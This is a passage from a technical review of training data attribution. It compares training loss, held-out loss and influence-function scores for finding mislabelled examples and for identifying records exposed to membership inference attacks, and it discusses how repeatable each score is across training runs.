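K and Søgaard inverted the Hessian exactly, so solver error can't explain the result for influence functions, though small changes in damping also changed the scores a lot. The top of the ranking changed somewhat less between runs than the full ranking did, probably because most training images have almost no effect on a given test image, so their order is left to chance.

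The unrounded reliability of influence functions is 0.014, so even a perfectly repeatable ranking couldn't have a correlation above 0.12 with their scores. The correlation between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining can't exceed about 0.02. Noise alone could therefore produce near-zero correlations with retraining from scratch, like those Bae and colleagues found, although their networks were different. According to the averaging formula, raising the reliability to 0.8 would take about 100 repetitions for leave-one-out effects and 280 for influence functions.

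TracIn's higher repeatability doesn't make it more accurate, since even a ranking by file name would be the same in every run. In K and Søgaard's tests, the methods whose results changed least between runs, including cosine similarity, were the worst at finding training examples the experimenters had tampered with. TracIn scores averaged over several models did best.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested whether leave-one-out effects could be distinguished from zero. They trained from ten sets of initial weights and kept five checkpoints from each run. The average p-value was 0.33 for 150 handwritten digits and 0.69 for 500 CIFAR-10 images. When only the batches varied, it fell to 0.025 and 0.49, so the initial weights were the larger source of noise. Larger models were also noisier. When only the batches varied,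 the average p-value for the digits rose from 0.025 in a two-layer network to 0.79 in a vision transformer.

Pure noise should give an average p-value of 0.5, so 0.69 suggests the test was too cautious. The comparisons between settings are more informative than the individual values. A few pairs of training and test images did show a clear effect in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs.

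*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) measured accuracy rather than repeatability. It compared influence estimates with the effects of retraining from the trained weights. On a small dataset of iris flowers, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the network widened from 8 to 50 units, and it also fell as layers were added. On MNIST, the paper tested the 40 training images with the most influence on the highest-loss test image. The correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for a ResNet-50.

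Some of that decline may come from noise in the retrained models. When Basu and colleagues trained an ImageNet model for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one of 1.2 million images. They suggest removing groups of examples to get a clearer signal. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) supports this, since agreement between predicted and actual effects dropped sharply when each retraining left out only one example. It also describes expected leave-one-out effects, which average the change over many retrainings.

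Averaging over many predictions may also make rankings more repeatable. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, ranked 5,000 synthetic training tasks by their effect on a tabular model's average performance on 22 real datasets. The mean Spearman correlation between repeated rankings was 0.85 for influence functions and 0.80 for TracIn, far above K and Søgaard's 0.01 for influence functions. However, each training task was a small dataset, so averaging is not the only difference between the two studies. Ranking tasks by similarity of internal representations also gave a correlation of 0.70 between repeated rankings, but removing the top 10% of tasks harmed performance less than removing random ones.

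### Self-influence

Self-influence, the closest counterpart to loss, appears to be much more repeatable. In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) compared self-influence rankings from two training runs that differed in batch size, data order and initialization. They did this for a model fine-tuned to answer questions and for another trained from scratch to translate German into English.

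| Self-influence method | Questions: Spearman | Questions: top-10% overlap | Translation: Spearman | Translation: top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnoldi, all layers | 0.80 | 78% | 0.77 | 45% |
| Arnoldi, last layers | 0.93 | 88% | 0.73 | 51% |
| TracIn, last layers | 0.95 | 87% | 0.90 | 65% |

The translation results are the harder test because the question-answering model started from pretrained weights. If the translation model's loss had a reliability of 0.9, its correlation with Arnoldi self-influence from all layers could be at most 0.83. The low overlap in the top 10% would still limit any attempt to choose the same few examples.

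Self-influence may be more repeatable than cross-influence because it tends to be large for examples that are hard for most networks, whereas a small change in a gradient's direction can reverse the sign of cross-influence. But the experiments used different data and approximations, so they don't isolate this cause. Arnoldi may also be repeatable partly because it ignores directions of low curvature.

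Self-influence rankings were less stable across architectures. When Bejan and colleagues computed scores from all layers, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.80 within one architecture to 0.62 between models with 220 million and 770 million parameters, and to 0.59 between models with different types of attention. Scores from the last layers had been the most repeatable within one architecture, but their correlations in these two comparisons were only 0.43 and 0.29.

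### Influence as a distribution

Averaging over runs reduces noise, but it also discards information about how an example's effect varies between runs. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two suspect training examples. Deleting the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting the second raises it by 1 point but only in one run out of ten, so both have an average effect of 0.1 points.

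| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Chance of a gain in one run | 100% | 10% |
| Expected best gain in 20 runs | 0.1 points | 0.88 points |

A team that can train only once should delete the first example, while a team that trains 20 models and keeps the best should delete the second. Which example is more influential depends on how the team will use the model, so more data about the two examples would not settle the question.

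Mlodozeniec and colleagues define a training point's influence as the change in the distribution of a model's outputs across training runs when that point is removed. One can measure this change by the shift in the mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution must move to match the other. In a regression with a single input, the most influential training point by shift in the mean was different from the most influential by Wasserstein distance. Removing the point with the largest Wasserstein distance moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

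*F-INE* uses a statistical test instead. An example has a large influence if the test can easily tell models trained with it from models trained without it. Panda and colleagues prove that when training consists of many similar steps, this becomes approximately as hard as telling two normal distributions apart. Each example's score is the distance between the two means, in standard deviations. This restores a complete ranking, but it still requires choosing a criterion, in this case detectability.

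The algorithm avoids retraining by comparing gradients from batches that include an example with gradients from batches that don't. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, its scores varied 64% less across three seeds, relative to their average size, than those from LESS, a version of TracIn. It was only 0.05% better than TracIn at finding wrong labels in MNIST.

### What a fair comparison must report

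To compare loss with influence, a study should measure how repeatable both scores are on the same data and architecture. With ten trained networks, for example, a team could split them into two groups of five and compute each training example's average loss and average self-influence within each group. The correlation between the two groups' rankings would measure the reliability of each score. Correlating loss from one group with self-influence from the other would then compare the two scores without noise shared from the same training runs. The team should separately report the correlation between loss and self-influence within each model.

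The same applies to top-k recall. A loss ranking that finds 55% of one group's top 500 photographs is close to the best one could expect if self-influence from the other group finds only 60%, but it is a poor substitute if self-influence finds 95%. Researchers should also report how many runs each average includes. If scores from one run had a reliability of 0.2, averaging over 16 models, the number in Dorseuil and colleagues' comparison, would raise it to 0.8.

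Noise in the scoring needs to be checked separately from noise in training, because the remedies differ. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) labelled problems for reinforcement learning by difficulty, based on 32 sampled answers from a language model. Scoring the same model twice produced about 81% as much disagreement as comparing separately trained models, so much of the apparent difference between runs came from having too few answers. For a fixed model, the loss on a given photograph and label has no such noise unless the training code randomly crops or distorts the image. Influence scores can have it, because solvers such as LiSSA estimate the Hessian from random examples. More solver samples reduce that noise, but reducing the noise from training requires more training runs.

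Researchers comparing loss with influence must also state which effect they are ranking and how they summarize it over runs. Average loss could reasonably predict average self-influence, but there is much less reason to expect it to predict which example's deletion would make a model's predictions more variable.

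## Do loss and influence find the same mislabelled examples?

The team with 50,000 photographs cares more about whether either ranking puts wrong labels near the top than about whether loss and influence agree. Researchers usually test this by adding wrong labels themselves, so they know which examples are mislabelled. Few of these tests compare influence with loss, and the two clearest comparisons have conflicting results about which is better.

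### The label-flipping test

The standard test has four steps:

1. Take a dataset whose labels are mostly correct and change some of them, often 10% or 20%.
2. Train a model on the altered data.
3. Rank the training examples by loss, self-influence or another score.
4. Work down the list and count how many of the changed labels appear in the first 10%, 20% and so on.

If the experimenter changes 5,000 of 50,000 labels, a random ranking puts about 1,000 of the mislabelled examples in the top 10,000, while a perfect ranking puts all 5,000 in the top 5,000. Many studies instead summarize the whole ranking with AUROC or average precision.

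The difficulty of the test depends on which wrong labels are used and how many there are. Garima and colleagues first trained a model on correct data, then changed 10% of the labels to whichever wrong class that model scored highest. A picture of a cat is then more likely to be labelled "dog" than "lorry", which is closer to a mistake a person might make. In their *Author Response* to the TracIn paper's reviewers, they expected any method based on self-influence to do poorly when more than about 30% of the labels are wrong. A likely reason is that wrong labels then start to support one another.

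### Why a wrong label raises both scores

If someone labels a spam email as legitimate, similar emails with correct labels still teach the model to call it spam. The model therefore gives the wrong label a low probability, and the loss is high. Self-influence is also high, because little else in the data supports the wrong label and the model would fit it even worse if the email were deleted.

In logistic regression, an example's estimated self-influence is (1 − p)²v, where p is the probability the model assigns to the given label and v is the prediction variance. If the model stays fixed, flipping the label replaces p with 1 − p and leaves v unchanged. For an email with p = 0.95, the flip raises the residual, 1 − p, from 0.05 to 0.95. Both scores detect the flip through this change, as the loss rises from 0.05 to 3.0 and the self-influence grows by a factor of 361.

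But the model also trains on the wrong label, and an example with high leverage pulls the prediction towards its own label. The table shows this effect in linear regression for four invented examples, along with the held-out loss from a model trained without each example.

| Example | Leverage | Leave-one-out residual | Training loss | Estimated self-influence | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
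| Wrong label, ordinary input | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Wrong label, unusual input | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Correct label, ordinary input | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Correct label, unusual input | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

Training loss ranks the correctly labelled ordinary example above the mislabelled unusual one because the model has already fitted the wrong label. Self-influence avoids that mistake but ranks the correctly labelled unusual example above the mislabelled ordinary one. Which ranking finds more errors depends on whether the wrong labels are mainly on unusual inputs and on how many correctly labelled examples are unusual. Held-out loss ranks both mislabelled examples above both correctly labelled ones here, though it too would fail on a correctly labelled example that a model trained on the other data predicts badly.

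### Direct comparisons

Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to detect spam in the Enron1 email collection from which words each email contained, using 4,147 training emails and 1,035 test emails. They flipped 10% of the training labels, then simulated a person checking the training emails and correcting any flipped labels. The emails were checked in order of self-influence, in order of training loss, or in random order. For the same number of checks, checking by self-influence found more of the flipped labels than checking by training loss, and the corrections restored test accuracy after fewer checks. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flipped emails, and the share of flipped labels found varied too little to see on their graph.

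Influence's lead over loss is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which labels were flipped. It may come from emails with rare words, which have high leverage, so the model can partly fit their wrong labels and lower their loss. But the experiment covers only one dataset and one simple model, for which the influence function is close to its theoretical ideal.

Wu, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0*, found no such advantage. Their system, Rain, traces wrong database query results back to wrong labels in the training data of a model the query uses. Their baselines included rankings by loss and by influence, the latter needing a separate calculation for every training record. The influence ranking found wrong labels about as well as loss or worse, and was by far the slowest method.

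Both baselines did worse when the errors were numerous and systematic. Wu and colleagues give the example of an engineer who writes a rule to label photographs of hot dogs automatically. If the rule fails on one kind of photograph, it mislabels every photograph of that kind in the same way. A model can learn that pattern, which gives the wrong labels a low loss. Deleting one of the photographs also has little effect, because the model still learns the same mistake from the others. Loss and self-influence can therefore miss the same errors.

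Rain avoids this problem by also using a user's complaint about a result, such as a customer count that is too low. It searches for the training records whose removal would correct that result. In some of Wu and colleagues' experiments, Rain found wrong labels when the other approaches found none. Rain uses a form of cross-influence, which loss alone can't reproduce.

### Correct labels that conflict with a pattern

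Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, compared four rankings: loss, gradient length, influence on the training set and self-influence. But they were looking for correctly labelled examples that go against a misleading pattern in the data, such as a seagull photographed in a desert when most seagulls appear by the sea. For each of four image datasets, they counted how many of the top k images were of this kind, where k was the total number of such images in the dataset.

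Self-influence did badly, with a precision mostly below 25%. Jung and colleagues explain that the desert seagull still looks like a seagull, so the other seagulls help the model label it correctly even without that photograph, whereas a seagull labelled "pigeon" has no such support. They also say that earlier methods using loss or gradients had limited success at detection, so there is little reason to expect loss to solve the problem.

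Their remedy was to compute self-influence after only five epochs, using a training loss that gives more weight to easy examples. This makes the network rely more on the background and less on the bird. The table compares this modified self-influence with ordinary self-influence, also computed after five epochs, on some of their datasets. Colored MNIST links digits to colours, and Corrupted CIFAR-10 links classes to types of image distortion.

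| Dataset | Share of images that break the pattern | Precision of ordinary self-influence | Precision of modified self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 32% | 92% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 38% | 44% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 63% | 38% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 50% |

The same formula can thus give very different results depending on how the network was trained, and the modified version is not always better. A fair test would compute loss and self-influence on the same network at the same epoch. If loss were measured at the end of training and self-influence after five epochs, any difference in results could be due to the timing rather than the choice of score.

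### Tests that leave out loss

Most label-flipping experiments compare influence methods only with each other. On CIFAR-10, Garima and colleagues found over 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of TracIn's ranking, but less than 50% when they used influence functions or another attribution method. With 5,000 wrong labels among 50,000 images, someone checking TracIn's first 10,000 images would find at least 4,000 of the wrong labels, and up to 60% of the images checked would be correctly labelled.

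A reviewer asked for a comparison with a method that selects examples by loss. Garima and colleagues replied in the *Author Response* that the test was "simply a way to compare influence techniques" and that they did not claim to have the best way of handling wrong labels. This defence is reasonable, but it means the result doesn't show whether a team should use TracIn instead of loss. A final-loss baseline might have done poorly, since the network fitted 99.6% of the altered training labels. Cumulative sample loss could have done much better, since it had an AUROC of about 0.99 on CIFAR-10 with random wrong labels.

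The omission has continued in recent work. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, changed 10% of the labels in sets of 1,000 images and compared four methods by AUROC. Their own method, also called Integrated Influence, adds up an example's influence as its label changes gradually from a reference value to the given one. TRAK is an attribution method that compresses gradients by random projection.

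| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.869 | out of memory |
| TracIn | 0.853 | 0.677 |
| TRAK | 0.866 | 0.728 |
| Integrated Influence | 0.885 | 0.736 |

These figures are well below the 0.99 for cumulative loss, but the two experiments are not comparable. The loss experiment used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, while the other used only 1,000, which provide much less evidence about which labels are wrong.

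Panda and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in MNIST and found that their method beat influence functions by 3.83% and TRAK by 13.85%, but again did not compare it with loss. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) also changed 20% of the labels in five text datasets, and compared the original influence function with five methods that take less compute.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) prefers self-influence to simpler measures such as loss because it has a firmer basis in theory. But the theory is about the effect of removing an example, and a wrong label is only one reason that effect might be large. Good results on simple data also may not carry over to harder data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) found over 90% of the wrong labels in MNIST with less than 1% false positives, but the scores of correct and wrong labels overlapped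 much more on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The paper suggests that the overlap came from limited training data, a more complex model and a Hessian restricted to the last layer.

### Held-out loss and human mistakes

Some of the best evidence for loss comes from research that did not test influence. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model on one part of a text dataset and ranked the examples in another part by loss. They compared this with Confident Learning, a method that adjusts a model's predicted probabilities using estimates of how often examples of one class are given another class's label.

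The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a ranking places errors near the top and has a maximum of 1. The errors in the IMDB and Amazon reviews occurred naturally, while those in the other datasets came from differences between human annotators.

| Dataset | Confident Learning with a simpler model | Loss of one language model | Loss of three language models combined |
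|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Recon legal documents | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Tweets, 5% errors | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Tweets, 20% errors | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs, 5% errors | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

On the tweets with 5% errors, checking the 10% with the highest loss found 88% of the errors. But most of the advantage came from the language model. Chong and colleagues also applied Confident Learning to the same combined language models, and it made almost no difference on the four datasets with known annotator errors. Across many models and settings, models with lower average loss on the task were also better at finding errors. A team may therefore gain more by improving its model than by using a more elaborate score.

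These results also concern held-out loss rather than training loss. Held-out loss avoids the main weakness of training loss, because a language model can't fit a wrong label it never trained on. The team with the photographs would need cross-validation to apply the method to its own training set. With five groups, this takes five training runs, each on 80% of the data.

Chong and colleagues also tested how realistic random flips are. In the tweets, random errors had distinctly high losses, while human errors had lower, more spread-out losses that were often similar to those for correct labels. People tend to mislabel ambiguous examples, and several people may make the same mistake. A model can learn these mistakes, as it can learn the errors of the hot-dog rule. Both loss and self-influence may therefore work less well on a real dataset than they do on random flips.

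In *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well influence methods find human labelling errors in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of the CIFAR datasets that people relabelled. They measured each training image's influence on a clean validation set, expecting mislabelled images to be harmful. At the end of training, influence functions computed with LiSSA had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.66, where random scores would give 0.5. With the checkpoint that gave the best results, the AUROC was as high as 0.79 on CIFAR-10N.

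Their own method reached 0.91 to 0.97. It first tunes the network on the clean validation set, then gives each training image the score

$$g^{\top}H_{\text{val}}^{-1}g$$

where g is the image's gradient and H_val is the Hessian of the validation loss. The same gradient appears on both sides, as in self-influence. In one test, ordinary influence on the tuned network had an AUROC of 0.42, while changing only the way of estimating the change in loss raised it to 0.96. This is strong evidence that the form of the score matters. A network tuned on clean labels might also give wrong labels a high loss, but Ye and colleagues did not compare their method with loss, so the inverse Hessian may or may not be necessary for such good results.

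### When is a label wrong?

Researchers who flip labels at random know which ones they changed, but real datasets often have no record of which labels are wrong. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet et al., 2024) defines a label as wrong if its true probability, given the input, falls below a chosen threshold. If 99% of inputs with certain features belong to one class and 1% to another, an example labelled as the rarer class counts as mislabelled at a threshold of 5% but not at 0.5%.

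People also disagree about which labels are wrong. Chong and colleagues asked workers to recheck 1,310 IMDB reviews that Confident Learning had flagged as possible errors, and checked the workers' honesty more strictly than an earlier study had. The workers agreed on a different label for 183 reviews, confirmed the original label for 769 and reached no majority on 358. In the earlier study, 173 had received a different label and 585 had kept the original. Some of the measured difference between two rankings on real errors may therefore come from the people who judged the labels.

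George and colleagues also point out that when an area of the data contains only a few examples from two different classes, the data alone can't show whether one label is wrong or the examples are rare exceptions. Mislabelled examples and exceptions may both have high loss and high self-influence. A person checking the photographs can usually tell a costume from a mistake, but a program that deletes the top 500 would remove both. Deleting the exceptions can harm accuracy on similar rare cases.

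### The same errors in a different order

Two rankings may find exactly the same wrong labels but agree on little else. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 photographs have wrong labels, and loss and self-influence both place all 5,000 at the top, but their orders within the mislabelled and correctly labelled groups are unrelated. Both rankings then get a perfect score on the label-flipping test, but their Spearman correlation is only about 0.27, and they share only about 50 of their top 500 photographs.

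With only 500 wrong labels, the two top-500 lists would be identical, but the correlation over the whole dataset would fall to about 0.03. Label-flipping tests therefore provide little evidence about whether loss can replace self-influence for ranking correctly labelled photographs. They also don't measure how accurate an influence estimate is, because a perfect estimate of self-influence could do worse than TracIn if it gave rare, correctly labelled photographs higher scores than mislabelled ones.

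### Outliers at the top of influence lists

High-loss examples also appear often near the top of cross-influence rankings. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (*RelatIF*, 2020) listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. These 50,000 places went to only 4,869 different training images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.511. Many of the most influential examples in such lists are outliers or have wrong labels.

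This happens because an example with a large gradient can move the parameters a long way, which affects many predictions. In a two-class illustration, one outlier was the most influential training example for a whole region of inputs, and five other high-loss examples were the most influential for the remaining inputs. A list of high-loss examples may therefore overlap with the influence lists for many different predictions. It could help someone debug the model, but it doesn't explain any one prediction well.

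RelatIF looks for more specific explanations by dividing each example's influence on the test prediction by the square root of its self-influence:

$$\frac{\text{influence of example } i \text{ on the test loss}}{\sqrt{\text{self-influence of example } i}}$$

With this score, the same 50,000 places contained an average of 26,430 different images, and the average probability of their labels rose to 0.928. For each of 100 handwritten digits, Barshan and colleagues also removed the top training example and retrained a logistic regression. Removing the examples chosen by RelatIF changed the parameters about a tenth as much as removing those chosen by ordinary influence.

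In two-class logistic regression, dividing the influence on the test loss by the square root of self-influence cancels the size of the training example's residual. The influence has the residual as a factor, and the square root of self-influence has its absolute value as a factor, so only the sign remains. A high loss then doesn't raise an example's rank, which depends on the direction in which the example moves the model.

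## How well does loss recover what retraining reveals?

Label-flipping tests measure whether a ranking finds wrong labels, not whether it orders examples by how much they change the model. Retraining can measure that, but removing one photograph and retraining once is not enough, because chance differences between runs usually hide the effect. A stronger test is to train hundreds of models, each on a random half of the data, much as Feldman and Zhang did to estimate memorization scores. Researchers can then check which low-compute score best finds the photographs whose presence makes the clearest difference.

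Most data of this kind come from privacy audits, which test whether an outsider could tell from a model's outputs that it was trained on a particular person's record. Auditors need a ranking because averages can hide serious risks. *TRAP* (2026) cites an audit of medical imaging models in which an attack identified some patients' data almost perfectly, although it barely beat chance across all patients.

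### Comparing models trained with and without an example

A membership inference attack predicts whether a model was trained on a given example. One of the strongest attacks, LiRA, compares the model's loss on the example with the losses of reference models trained with and without it. The example's attack success rate is the share of models for which the prediction is correct. This rate is about 50% if training on the example has no detectable effect on the model, and close to 100% if the effect is obvious.

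The success rate depends on the leave-one-out effect and the noise between training runs. If the losses in both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their averages are d standard deviations apart, the best possible guess is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares two invented photographs.

| Photograph | Average loss with it in training | Average loss without it | Standard deviation | Success rate |
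|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 84% |
| B | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 69% |

Deleting B has twice the effect of deleting A, but A's presence is easier to detect.

In linear regression, the two measures give nearly the same order. Dorseuil and colleagues show that, with normally distributed inputs and a large dataset, training on an example multiplies its held-out loss by a factor slightly below 1 that depends on the example only through its leverage. For an example with a large error ε, it follows that

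$$d^2\;\approx\;\frac{\varepsilon^2\,\bar h}{\sigma^2\,(n-p)}\;=\;\frac{\text{expected leave-one-out effect}}{2\sigma^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the targets. Since σ² is the same for every example, the example with the larger expected effect is also the easier one to detect. In a neural network the noise can differ between examples, so the match is looser. Even so, *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* reports that LiRA scores correlated strongly with a retraining-based measure of memorization, and Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, point to earlier work that links the two in theory.

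The success rate is an estimate. With 200 models, an example whose true rate is 50% has a measured rate with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Even if no example left any trace, chance would give the top 1% measured rates above about 58%. When few examples in a dataset are truly exposed, much of the measured top 1% is there by chance, and no score can find that part.

### Loss against last-layer influence

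Dorseuil and colleagues ran this test on eight dataset-model pairs. For each pair, they trained 200 reference models to measure attack success rates, plus 16 separate target models. They then scored each target model's training examples by loss, gradient norm (the length of the gradient) and self-influence restricted to the last layer.

The image datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and the other two datasets are tables of house prices and building energy use. In the two pairs marked "linear", only a linear classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network was trained. The table shows what percentage of the 1% of examples that are truly most exposed appears in the top 5% of each ranking, with the standard deviation across the 16 target models. A random ranking would score 5%.

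| Dataset and model | Loss | Gradient norm | Last-layer influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, small BERT | 28.2 ± 2.4 | 5.3 ± 1.1 | 28.8 ± 2.6 |
| SST-2, BERT, linear | 10.7 ± 1.6 | 7.2 ± 1.9 | 8.9 ± 1.6 |
| California Housing, ridge regression | 12.3 ± 2.8 | 12.3 ± 2.8 | 13.2 ± 2.5 |
| California Housing, multilayer perceptron | 52.2 ± 6.7 | 22.5 ± 6.9 | 75.5 ± 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 53.7 ± 2.5 | 36.8 ± 2.5 | 62.2 ± 2.2 |
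| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5 ± 1.5 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 35.2 ± 4.6 |
| BloodMNIST, DINOv2, linear | 74.3 ± 6.4 | 82.3 ± 3.9 | 87.1 ± 9.0 |
| UCI Energy, multilayer perceptron | 12.5 ± 16.7 | 14.6 ± 21.0 | 39.6 ± 32.7 |

Influence beats loss on seven of the eight pairs, but its lead varies a lot. On the California Housing perceptron, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the lead is clearly larger than the spread between models. On the fully fine-tuned BERT and ridge regression, it is less than one percentage point. Loss is slightly ahead on the linear BERT classifier, which Dorseuil and colleagues suspect learned very little, since its training loss hardly fell.

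On BloodMNIST and UCI Energy, influence leads loss by 13 and 27 points, but the ranges overlap. The standard deviations show how much the result could differ for a team with a single model. An average over 16 models is about four times as precise as one model's result, so the BloodMNIST lead is probably real, even if some individual models show the opposite. The UCI Energy result is much weaker evidence because each model trained on only 307 examples, so the top 1% is about three examples and finding one more raises recall by 33 points.

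Dorseuil and colleagues also tested the Newton step, which corrects the influence estimate for high leverage. Its results were within four points of those from influence on seven pairs and about six points lower on UCI Energy, so the correction made little difference here.

Gradient norm did worse than loss on five pairs, and on the fine-tuned BERT it was no better than a random ranking. This may be because gradient norm leaves out the inverse Hessian and so ignores how much the other training examples resist a change in the parameters. However, loss and gradient norm have identical results for ridge regression, including the standard deviation. The length of the parameter gradient also depends on the length of the input, so it would normally rank examples differently from loss. The baseline may therefore be a gradient with respect to the input, which would make it weaker evidence about whether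 the Hessian is needed.

### Recall and Spearman correlation disagree

The next table uses a stricter measure, the share of the truly most exposed 1% of examples that each ranking also places in its top 1%. A random ranking would score 1%. The last two columns give each score's Spearman correlation with the attack success rate.

| Dataset and model | Recall, loss | Recall, influence | Spearman, loss | Spearman, influence |
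|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, small BERT | 5.4% | 6.9% | 0.474 | 0.389 |
| SST-2, BERT, linear | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| California Housing, ridge | 3.2% | 7.5% | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| California Housing, perceptron | 22.6% | 46.5% | 0.276 | 0.297 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.3% | 24.5% | 0.813 | 0.814 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.4% | 13.1% | 0.658 | 0.689 |
| BloodMNIST | 33.2% | 47.3% | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| UCI Energy | 2.0% | 14.7% | 0.528 | 0.540 |

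Loss has almost the same correlation as last-layer influence but is worse at finding the most exposed examples. On CIFAR-10, their correlations differ by only 0.001, yet influence finds 24.5% of the most exposed images and loss finds 17.3%. On the fine-tuned BERT, loss has a higher correlation than influence but lower recall. Dorseuil and colleagues explain that most examples have success rates near 50%, where the true order is largely noise, so the correlation mostly reflects examples that nobody needs to rank.

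Neither score is very good on the stricter measure. A team that could check only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would miss about three quarters of the most exposed ones, even if it chose which images to check by influence score.

### Full-network influence and computing time

For CIFAR-10 and the California Housing perceptron, Dorseuil and colleagues also computed influence over all layers. On CIFAR-10, this full-network influence had a strict recall of 14.9%, below both loss and last-layer influence, but the highest Spearman correlation of all, 0.821. On California Housing, its strict recall was 24.6%, about the same as loss and roughly half that of last-layer influence.

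The solver converged only with a damping value of 10, which Dorseuil and colleagues call notably high. When damping is much larger than the curvature, the damped Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the score ranks examples roughly by gradient length. So although a practical version of full-network influence did badly in this experiment, an exact version might do better.

Scoring one CIFAR-10 model took 2.2 hours with full-network influence and 30 seconds with last-layer influence. Training the 200 reference models took 13 hours. Across the eight pairs, last-layer scoring took between 3 seconds and 3 minutes per model, roughly 1,200 to 12,000 times less than training the reference models. Using loss would save at most 3 minutes per model, so at this scale computing time is a weak reason to choose it over last-layer influence.

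### Held-out loss does better than training loss

Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the scoring on examples that each target model had not trained on. The table shows the percentage of the top 1% found in the top 5%, as in their main comparison.

| Dataset and model | Training loss | Influence, training examples | Held-out loss | Influence, held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.7 | 62.2 | 74.6 | 78.7 |
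| CIFAR-100 | 23.5 | 35.2 | 43.2 | 46.9 |
| BloodMNIST | 74.3 | 87.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |
| California Housing, perceptron | 52.2 | 75.5 | 57.1 | 80.3 |
| California Housing, ridge | 12.3 | 13.2 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| UCI Energy | 12.5 | 39.6 | 25.0 | 54.2 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, held-out loss finds more of the exposed images than influence does on training examples, and adding leverage improves it by only about four points. So most of the information missing from training loss on these datasets was lost when the network fit the images. On the California Housing perceptron, held-out loss is only slightly better than training loss, and influence still leads by 23 points. The missing information there is probably leverage, which can vary widely in tabular data with a few unusual rows.

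Held-out losses for every photograph require at least two training runs, one on each half of the data.

### Other attacks and a case where loss wins

Last-layer influence identified examples vulnerable to two other attacks less reliably than those vulnerable to LiRA, especially in regression. One of these attacks, RMIA, measures how a model's loss changes when a training example is replaced with another rather than removed. The other trains a classifier to recognize the outputs of models that saw the example. Last-layer influence still beat loss in every comparison that used RMIA.

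In a ninth experiment, on a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, loss found 22.1% of the most exposed images and last-layer influence found 18.6%. The 3.5-point lead is small compared with the standard deviations of 5.4 and 3.8 points. Dorseuil and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Some of the networks fitted up to 99% of the training images, which makes the remaining losses uninformative. Leverage correlated so strongly with loss that it added little. They also had to approximate the Hessian with K-FAC because the last layer was large.

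A strong correlation between leverage and loss would explain the two performing equally well better than it explains leverage doing worse, so the K-FAC approximation or chance may account for the remaining gap. The images were also unusually vulnerable, with an average attack success rate of 83%, compared with 68% on CIFAR-10. When many images are close to the maximum, small measurement errors determine which of them fall in the top 1%.

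### Losses recorded throughout training

Dorseuil and colleagues used only the loss at the end of training. In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) recorded each example's loss after every epoch. Their score, LT-IQR, is the interquartile range of those losses, which is the width of the range containing the middle half of them.

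Suppose a network trains for 100 epochs and two photographs both end with a loss of 0.01. The ordinary photograph has a loss of 2 for the first 10 epochs and 0.01 afterwards, so both quartiles of its loss are 0.01 and its LT-IQR is zero. The unusual photograph has a loss of 2 for the first 60 epochs and 0.01 afterwards, so its quartiles are 0.01 and 2 and its LT-IQR is 1.99.

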